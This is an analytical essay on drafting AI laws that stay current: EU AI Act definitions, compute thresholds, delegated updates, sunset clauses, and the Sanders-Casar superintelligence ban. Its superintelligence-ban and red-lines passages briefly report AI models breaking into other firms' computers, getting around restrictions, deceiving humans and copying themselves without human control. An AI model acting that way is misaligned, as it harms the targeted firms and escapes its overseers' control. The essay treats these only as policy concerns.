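# Technology neutrality and future-proofing in drafting AI statutes

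## What technology neutrality means and which clauses keep a statute current

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate the uses and effects of a technology instead of naming a technique. Future-proofing is the wider aim of drafting a law so that it keeps serving its purpose as the technology changes. Both terms come up constantly in debates over artificial intelligence, especially over the European Union's AI Act, the general AI law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the difficulty in writing AI statutes lies in the difference between the two, although politicians and companies often treat them as synonyms.

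A statute's words stay fixed until a legislature changes them, but technology keeps changing, so the law can come to cover too little or too much. A rule about "expert systems", the programs of hand-written rules that dominated commercial AI in the 1980s, would not cover any modern chatbot. A law could instead cover too much if it put duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a fixed amount of computation, set so that only the few largest developers reach it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computation used to train AI has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training run would be 64 times bigger after three years, and a model that was once at the frontier would be a middling one still subject to duties meant for the frontier.

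Neutral drafting promises two benefits, which its advocates tend to conflate. One is a longer-lasting law, because wording that names no technique does not become outdated when the technique does. The other is room for innovation, because the state does not favor a particular method and firms can choose whichever works best. Emissions trading is the standard example, since it puts a price on carbon and lets each firm decide how to cut emissions. But a law can deliver one benefit without the other. A ban on all automated hiring decisions would be neutral about technique and might last for decades, but it would leave no room for innovation in that field.

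### From telephone networks to the AI Act

Technology neutrality entered EU law through telecommunications. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002) put all transmission networks under one framework as telephony, media and computing were converging. It required national regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability" of neutral regulation, meaning regulation that neither imposes a particular type of technology nor discriminates in its favour. Regulators therefore had to weigh neutrality but did not always have to follow it. Governments could still take proportionate steps to promote particular services, and the directive gives the example of digital television, which uses radio spectrum more efficiently. The main aim was fair competition between networks, which is the innovation benefit of neutrality. The statute's longevity was at most a by-product,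 though the directive stayed in force until December 2020.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it presented its definition of AI as both technology-neutral and future-proof, as though the first ensured the second. One researcher tested that assumption by reading nine policy documents from the Act's history, including the final text, all of which explicitly mention neutrality or future-proofing. Most treat the two as nearly the same thing. Industry groups emphasized room for innovation, civil society groups emphasized lasting protection of people's rights, and the EU institutions emphasized both. The researcher then examined the Act's scope, its capacity to anticipate risks and its enforcement, and concluded that neutrality and future-proofing can diverge, because neutral wording helps a law last only where it widens what the law can cover.

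Nine documents that all use the words in question are good evidence of how people argued, but weaker evidence of how well the law will stay current. The conclusion depends heavily on one episode, the late addition of general-purpose models to the Act, which is documented in the drafts.

### A list of techniques becomes a function

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system by how its developers had built it. Software counted if it used at least one technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that humans had set. The annex listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, together with search and optimisation methods. *AI or More*, by Raimond Dufour and three co-authors on Oxford Law Blogs, quotes the definition and objects that it covered virtually every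 known technique, including those behind calculators and decision trees, but offered no protection against future ones. It proposes dropping the word "AI" and regulating all digital technology according to risk.

The Commission expected the list to age, so recital 6 of the proposal, in EU Monitor's copy, provides for the Commission to update it through delegated acts, which change details of a law under a power granted by the legislature. In the member states' written comments, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), at least one delegation, apparently Slovakia's, was uneasy about this and cited the limits that Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets on such powers. That article allows delegation only for "non-essential elements" of a law, and it is hard to see how the definition of a law's whole subject could be non-essential.

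The legislators eventually dropped the list of techniques. The final text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Naming no techniques leaves some uncertainty about borderline systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and call for assessing each system on its own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

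The Commission cannot change the Act's definition of AI by delegated act, although the researcher who read the nine documents also lists the definition among the things it can change that way. The proposal did allow this, through its annex. The European Commission's *Article 97* page, current to 27 July 2026, lists every provision that carries such a power. The list includes Article 51(3), on the compute threshold for general-purpose models, but not Article 3, which contains the definition. In 2026, legislators had to pass a full amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to clarify and narrow the meaning of "safety component", a term in Article 3 that helps decide which systems count as high-risk. They did not change the definition of an AI system.

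### The models that had no intended purpose

The 2021 definition covers large language models, just as the final one does. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the problem was how the proposal assigned duties. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, with strict rules for systems such as software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A model that can write a poem, a contract or a piece of malware has no single intended purpose, so it fit none of the proposal's categories.

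Legislators had already noticed general-purpose AI systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise draft from a year before ChatGPT, contains a new article that exempts them. Under that draft, these systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, so selling one "should not trigger any of the requirements". The exemption is the logical result of use-based drafting, which applies no rule where no use is defined.

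After ChatGPT's release, legislators changed course and wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. France, Germany and Italy at first opposed this two-tier scheme, arguing that it would break with the Act's technology-neutral character because the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, made much the same complaint along with other industry signatories.

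Rules for one class of model, with a threshold that counts arithmetic operations, are technology-specific by any reasonable reading. But under the 2021 exemption, no duties would have attached to the best-known AI systems of the decade until somebody turned one into a particular high-risk product. In this case, departing from neutrality kept the Act's scope from going out of date within months, though it also introduced a numerical threshold, which becomes outdated as well.

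*Defining Technologies of our Time*, a drafting handbook by Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), traces legal definitions of AI from 2018 onwards. ChatGPT prompted a push to amend definitions based on what AI can do, including the influential one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in the US Congress, instead used a neutral definition based on automated decisions and their effect on people, and its wording needed no update. Congress never passed the bill, so courts have not tested the definition. The bill is also limited to decisions, so it would probably not cover a model that helps someone write malware, because the model decides nothing about a consumer.

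### Training compute

Legislators settled on training compute as their measure, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while chip speed is given in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take roughly 53,000 chips running for a week, or 4,400 running for twelve weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

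Compute thresholds appeal to drafters largely because of timing. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, but they can estimate its training compute before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, training takes so much planning and advance allocation of computing resources that providers can know before it ends whether they will cross the threshold. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also verify the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

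Training compute is a crude measure of danger, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour using it, call it an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and improvements made after the main training run can raise ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer evaluation, and would base the safeguards a developer must adopt on the results of that evaluation.

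Sources also differ on what a model's compute total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while recital 111 of the AI Act adds later stages such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The difference hardly mattered when they wrote in 2024, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. If developers move more of their compute into the later stages, two honest firms could report very different totals for the same model. A drafter who wants a firm number therefore has to define what it includes.

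### Six drafting tools and what happens when nobody acts

Drafters have six main tools for keeping a law current. In practice, the tools differ in who must act and what happens to the law if that person does not. The model clauses below are illustrations for an imaginary statute.

A functional definition describes what a system does:

> "AI system" means a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions, whatever technique it uses.

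A broad standard can stay current without amendment because regulators and courts apply its wording to new systems case by case. Until they do, companies have to guess how it applies to them. That uncertainty is a large part of the argument for bright-line rules, which depend on an easily checked fact such as a number.

Where a law does need a number, the drafter can place it outside the statute:

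> A developer shall notify the Regulator before training a model with more compute than the amount that the Minister sets by regulations.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended this approach for a planned British bill, arguing that primary legislation should largely leave thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to authorities with the competence and money to handle them. The approach is weakest at the start, because the duty has no content until the Minister sets an amount, and a minister who dislikes the law can disable it by waiting.

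A delegated update avoids that gap, because the legislature writes the first number itself and gives an executive body the power to change it:

> The Commission may amend the threshold in section 10 by delegated act to reflect advances in algorithms and hardware.

If the executive does nothing, the old threshold stays in force. Ahead of August 2026, MLex reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the EU's threshold, even though experts and governments had urged it to. To change the threshold under Article 97, the Commission consults national experts, adopts the change and notifies the Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect unless one of them objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

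American drafters can still use a delegated-update clause after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. The Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but Congress can still expressly give an agency a specific power, as a delegated-update clause does. Cavello and colleagues go too far in holding that drafters have lost this option because Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

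A frontier-connected threshold moves with the largest training run so far, without a new decision:

> On the first day of each quarter, the threshold becomes one-tenth of the training compute of the largest model in the Regulator's register.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) studies thresholds of this type. In its data, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would have put the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. No minister or legislature has to act, but somebody has to know how large the largest training run was. The paper relies on a database from the research group Epoch AI, and many of the compute figures in it are estimates. If the Regulator neglects the register, the threshold stops moving. A model can also drop out of the law without becoming any less capable. Once any developer trains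 a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold rises to 10<sup>26</sup> and the law no longer covers Gemini Ultra.

A review clause obliges someone to look at the law again:

> By 1 January 2029, and every two years after that, the Minister shall report to Parliament on whether the definitions and thresholds in this Act still serve its purpose.

The Council of the European Union's 2021 draft included a clause of this kind, which would have required the Commission to assess every 24 months whether the lists of techniques and high-risk uses needed amendment. The law changes only if the Minister reports and the legislature then legislates. The clause does set a date for the report and, if the Minister complies, produces a public document that critics can cite.

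With a sunset clause, the penalty for inaction is the end of the law:

> Part 3 ceases to have effect on 31 December 2031 unless Parliament renews it by Act before that date.

The legislature cannot ignore a sunset clause, because the rules lapse unless their supporters assemble a majority a second time, so opponents only have to delay. Article 97 of the AI Act also sets a time limit, but its default is renewal. The Commission's delegated powers run for five years, most of them from 1 August 2024, and are then extended for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends.

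## Legal arguments for flexible drafting and for bright-line rules

The choice between fixed rules and open-ended standards predates AI law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. In Kaplow's analysis, they differ in when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature sets the limit before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive.

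Rules usually take more work to create, since the legislature has to study roads and accidents before it can set a speed limit of 55. Standards take more work to use, because every driver who wants to obey has to guess what speed a court would call excessive, and every court has to do the research that the legislature skipped. Rules suit conduct that happens often, because the legislature writes a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard each time they apply it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

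A rough inequality captures the trade-off. Suppose that a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard, saves *s* each time somebody applies it, and stays usable for *T* years, with *n* applications a year. The rule is cheaper overall when

*n* × *T* × *s* > *F*

In an imaginary AI law where *F* is $3 million and *s* is $100,000, the rule pays for itself after 30 applications. If ten developers each plan two large training runs a year, the law is applied 20 times a year. A rule that lasts three years is then applied 60 times, twice the break-even number, but if it is out of date after one year, the standard would have been cheaper.

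On this account, the small number of frontier AI firms and the fast-changing facts seem to weigh against rules, but many more companies need to know whether the law covers them. Thousands train or adapt models, and a compute threshold lets nearly all of them establish in a few minutes that they are not covered. Only a handful ever have to work out what a covered developer must do. That favors a numerical threshold for deciding who is covered and a standard for what they must then do, which is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler propose.

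Standards also work less well when cases are rare. Courts give "reasonable care" a definite meaning by deciding cases, so if a few developers settle their lawsuits or never face any, the phrase could remain undefined for a decade. When courts do rule, the decision might concern models that nobody uses any more.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. Critics of compute thresholds complain that a single number catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones. This is an objection to the rule's simplicity, and a more complex rule could partly address it, for instance by adding test scores or the number of users, though each addition makes the rule harder to check.

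### The case for bright lines

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a compute threshold gives it notice of its legal duties in time to change its plans or hire safety staff. If the duties depend on the model's abilities, the developer may not learn that they apply until it has paid for training. Notice matters even more where the penalty is prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

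Bright lines are also easy to check. Experts can argue for weeks over whether a developer took reasonable care, and many of the people qualified to judge work for the companies under scrutiny. A dispute over whether a training run passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is mostly about records, which a small regulator can handle, and a new AI regulator is likely to be small.

Bright-line rules also give officials less room to play favorites, because a numerical threshold applies equally to the government's friends and critics. Applying a standard to only five companies amounts to something like five individual decisions, and an official who may decide which models are "dangerous" can use that power against a company whose politics the government dislikes.

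Bright-line rules are arguably harder to weaken through lobbying once they are enacted, because changing a number requires a visible change to the text. Companies still lobby over numbers, and they do so hardest while legislators are writing them. But a standard can weaken with no change to the text if the regulator issues generous guidance or never brings certain cases. Companies' own conduct can also shape a standard. If the regulator judges reasonable care partly by what the industry does, a company that adopts a costly safeguard makes the standard stricter for every company, including itself, so each has a reason not to adopt one.

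These are good arguments, and advocates of flexible drafting tend to pass over them too quickly. But most of them are about how easy a number is to apply, and such a number can still measure the wrong thing. A developer can also stay just below a known threshold, or move its compute into a stage of training that the law does not count.

### Laws that go out of date on purpose

*Structuring Techlaw* (2021), by Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, treats the choice between neutral and technology-specific laws as a trade-off that varies from case to case. A neutral law copes better with new technology, but its wording is vaguer and it may apply to situations its drafters never considered. A specific law is clearer and easier to confine to the problem at hand.

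Paul Ohm, a law professor, went further and counted obsolescence as an advantage in *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), a symposium issue of the Texas Law Review. When a law names a technology and that technology changes, the law no longer fits and the legislature has to reconsider it. A technology-neutral law continues to apply, so a power granted over telephones extends to whatever replaces them without a new vote.

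The history of American surveillance law, Ohm's subject, gives his argument mixed support. The federal statute on pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone dials, used the language of telephone lines until 2001. Congress then revisited it and extended it to "routing" and "addressing" information on electronic networks, but it did so within weeks of the September 11 attacks, which hardly allowed for calm reconsideration. Another provision, written in 1986 when few people kept old messages on a server, let police obtain emails without a search warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to end that distinction, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

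An outdated law does not force anyone to act, but it gives some people a reason to ask for a change, and who they are matters a great deal. When a surveillance law stops working for the police, they are organized and know how to reach Congress. When a fixed compute threshold starts to burden mid-sized companies, those companies will complain. But if an AI law misses a new kind of dangerous system, the people at risk may not know, and the developers who do know have a strong incentive to keep quiet. Ohm's argument therefore works better for AI laws that become too broad with age than for those that become too narrow.

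### A ban on superintelligence as a test

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, combines both styles of drafting. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by ability, not by technique. The definition changed before the bill was introduced. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, it covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced version covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A second branch of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction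 or disempowerment of humanity.

Matching people at many tasks is a very different test from outperforming them at most tasks, and current models arguably already pass the first. The penalty for individuals is up to 20 years in prison, so the choice between these wordings matters a great deal.

The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A single characteristic would be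 enough to make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system.

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argues that the ban would outlaw models already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. He also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

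A press release does not bind a court, and a judge could read "automate" to mean automating the whole research process, in which case the bill would not cover today's models. But a company could not safely rely on that reading, because the bill punishes recklessness as well as intent. The objection is persuasive as a complaint about lack of fair notice, even if a court would eventually have narrowed the text.

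The sponsors had partly accepted this charge before the article appeared. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs. But both sponsors regard the strongest current models as the problem. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites recent cases in which companies' models broke into other firms' computers, and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if their safeguards fell behind. On that view, a law that spared every existing model would miss the danger. In November Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses that term once without defining it, so the shorter bill would need to supply a definition.

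The bill's other main provision, a bright-line rule, would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. A developer could tell from its own plans whether the pause applied. It is less certain when the pause would end. Stan reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could therefore lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing out minimal rules. A fixed end date would be easier to check, but it might arrive before the rules were ready.

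Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American nuclear law, however, can define the material it controls physically, as plutonium or enriched uranium, which a laboratory can test for. Nobody has an equally settled test for the capacity to deceive humans. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to a controlled material, which helps explain why drafters keep using it.

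Advocates of international limits face the same gap. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Its organizers' examples describe behavior and uses, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, AI that impersonates people, and systems that copy themselves without human control. None includes a numerical threshold, and despite the name "red lines", each is a standard until somebody specifies a test, such as how much human help a system may receive before it no longer counts as copying itself.

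By contrast, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technology laws should be rare and temporary. Ohm and Dickinson both expect early laws to fit badly after a while, but Ohm wants the legislature to return to the subject, while Dickinson wants it to hesitate before legislating at all. The case for hesitation is strong where general law on fraud, negligence or discrimination already applies and a court can compensate people after they are harmed, but it is weak for the disasters that Sanders and Casar have in mind, which would leave no time to learn from the first one.

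A time limit can also make a drastic law easier to accept. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, opposes the bill's permanent ban because he thinks it goes too far. But he is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and he wants a federal AI agency.

### Letting someone else change the number

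Delegated updates are a possible compromise, in which the statute sets a bright line and an executive body moves it when the facts change. Critics object that this power lets the executive body decide whom the law covers. An agency that cuts a threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may put duties on companies that no legislator had in mind, and one that raises the threshold can free a favored firm. Another worry is uncertainty, because developers plan large training runs months ahead and might begin under one threshold and finish under another. If the line moves without warning, developers lose much of the notice that made bright lines attractive.

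In the United States, the debate also depends on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court ended forty years of courts deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make and defend their decisions, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

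The effect on AI drafting depends on the wording. Suppose that a statute puts duties on developers of "frontier models" and leaves the term undefined. If the agency adopts a definition and a company sues, the court will now decide for itself what the term means. Suppose instead that the statute says:

> The Secretary may by rule define "frontier model" and shall base the definition on training compute, tested abilities or both.

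Here Congress has given the choice to the agency, and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect such a grant while checking that the agency stays within it. Courts also require clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. An express power to adjust a threshold is therefore much easier to defend in court than a power to pause AI development that an agency infers from general statutory language. *Loper Bright* applies only to federal agencies. State courts follow their own states' law on how much to defer to state agencies, which matters because states have passed most American AI laws.

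The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, replies to the critics that a drafter can keep delegated updates and limit the danger. It recommends fixed review dates, set procedures, an updater with the competence to do the work, and bounds on each change. A clause on those lines might read:

> Each January the Regulator shall review the threshold. After publishing its evidence and receiving comments for 60 days, it may raise or lower the threshold by no more than a factor of three, with effect from the following January.

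Developers would know when the threshold could change and by how much, and a company planning a training run in March could rely on the current figure until the end of the year. But if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a threshold that can only triple each year will steadily fall behind the largest training runs, even with a diligent regulator. Competence is harder to secure through drafting, because a later government can cut the staff of any expert body the statute names.

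The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley, sets a tighter limit on delegation. According to the summary site Congress Docket, it covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Secretary of Energy could replace that definition by rule, but only with the approval of Congress. This leaves the Secretary little room to overreach, but it also gives up most of the speed of delegation, since the old threshold stays in force until Congress acts, as it would without the clause.

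The EU reverses that default by letting the Commission's change stand unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Federal drafters in the United States cannot copy this arrangement because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress can still overturn an agency's rule, but both houses must pass a measure and send it to the president, whose own administration will often have written the rule.

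The two sides ultimately disagree about how institutions will behave. Supporters of delegation predict that legislatures will leave outdated thresholds in place for years and that a well-chosen agency will correct them. Supporters of bright lines predict that agencies will fail to use this power or yield to the largest companies, and that "reasonable care" will stay vague long after the law takes effect. If Ohm is right, legislatures will revisit specific laws when those laws no longer fit the technology. Argument cannot establish which of these predictions are correct, or the value of *T*, the number of years a threshold stays usable.

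## Measurements of how fast a compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As training runs grow, it covers more models that are far behind the frontier, and as training methods improve, models with a given capability begin to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

### How long a tenfold change takes

A quantity that multiplies by *g* every year has multiplied by *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. Setting that equal to ten gives the time a tenfold change takes:

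*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. At fourfold growth *t* is 1.66 years, and at fivefold growth it is 1.43. A model that matches the world's largest in training compute therefore has only a tenth as much as the largest 17 to 20 months later.

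Individual training runs roughly fit this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute therefore grew 24-fold in 28 months, or slightly less than fourfold a year. Grok 4's training run is the largest known, but companies have probably done larger ones since without publishing the figures.

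If a threshold stops being useful once the frontier has moved tenfold, Kaplow's choice between rules and standards is close. At 20 applications a year, the hypothetical AI rule that breaks even after 30 applications would take a year and a half to do so.

It is harder to say how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's dashboard has figures for most other trends in AI, but not for this one. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years. The estimate predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis which found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big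 an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Progress may therefore well be faster than the eight-month figure implies.

Suppose two drafters both choose a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. One wants the law to apply only to models near the frontier. At fivefold growth a year, that drafter should raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> after two years. The other wants the law to apply to any model with a particular ability, such as finding security holes in software, and should lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> over the same period if the eight-month halving estimate holds. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 200. A clause requiring a regulator to keep the threshold "up to date" is therefore close to meaningless unless the law also states which purpose the threshold serves.

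Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They see cheaper computing as a reason to raise it, because it brings smaller firms into scope, and evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless would be another. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the hardware for a training run of fixed size gets about a third cheaper each year. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes a little under six years, so a threshold takes much longer to start covering small firms than to fall behind the frontier.

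### How many models a fixed number captures

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used these trends to forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They project how much compute developers will use for training each year, divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and count the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028 they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>, with a median of 81.

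The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows at an increasing rate. Their median for 10<sup>25</sup> is 45 models at the end of 2025 and 77 a year later, and it more than doubles in the following two years. For a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for.

The forecast assumes that compute will keep growing and that developers will divide it among models much as they did before. Kumar and Manning tested the method on earlier years, but they had little data to test it with because no model had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before GPT-4.

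Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, reaches a similar result from different inputs, including spending on chips and the length of training runs. It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms. That range is wide for a forecast less than two years ahead, and legislatures usually have to look further ahead. Epoch AI also counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, so a regulator would probably see more models above the threshold.

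Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The count dates from around June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which also says that about two models at or above the threshold appeared each month during 2024. Six more months at that pace would have brought the total to 45 at the end of 2025, matching Kumar and Manning's median forecast. I would not read much into the match, because the last twelve models are extrapolated and Kumar and Manning took their data from Epoch AI. The list ends too early to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026.

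The count is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Inflection-2.5's developer said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4 would be 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold. Epoch AI put it at 10<sup>25</sup> anyway, because it outperforms an older model from the same company that used that much. A regulator who can demand the developer's records has less of this problem than an outside forecaster.

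The same list roughly indicates how much the type of threshold matters. It has a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models. A threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, would cover six of them.

### Computation that happens after training

The measurements above cover only training compute. A model also uses compute each time it answers, and using more often improves the answer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, and a correct solution is easy to recognize, as when a program either runs or crashes. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true gain is smaller, but the training compute is the same whether the model makes one attempt or 100.

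In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that capability is moving from training to use in this way, and also through software that gives a model tools and memory. The paper calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." It mainly classifies possible controls, so the evidence for this has to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI's index of capabilities provides some. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. GPT-5 even used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because the company focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this.

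A developer can make a model more capable without adding to the training computation that the law counts. Adding the computation behind each answer to the total would not work, because whoever runs the model decides how much to use after the model exists. Ansari instead looks at controls on the use of models, such as monitoring by cloud providers. Fifteen of the 20 controls in the paper rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari would keep training thresholds to pick out models for a closer look.

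In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use early rules based on pre-training compute, the compute used in the main training run, as their example of how a proxy can go wrong. They instead define a frontier system as one whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition tracks capability directly, but they acknowledge that the number of systems it covers would vary with the pace of progress.

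### Other things a threshold could measure

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI in 2024. The result, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compares four kinds of threshold:

| What the threshold measures | When the developer knows the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer, such as its number of employees | Before training | Small firms can build very capable models |
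| Cost, including training compute | Estimated before training | Weak guide to risk; needs frequent updates |
| Evaluated risk, such as results on hacking tests | After the model exists | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| Downstream impact, such as number of users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know who uses them |

The report is most critical of thresholds based on developer size. A head-count rule could miss companies like DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built influential models with a small staff, and it would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Evaluated risk and downstream impact are closest to what most AI laws address, but developers learn these figures late. A duty to take care over training data does little good if a company finds out only after release that the law covered it.

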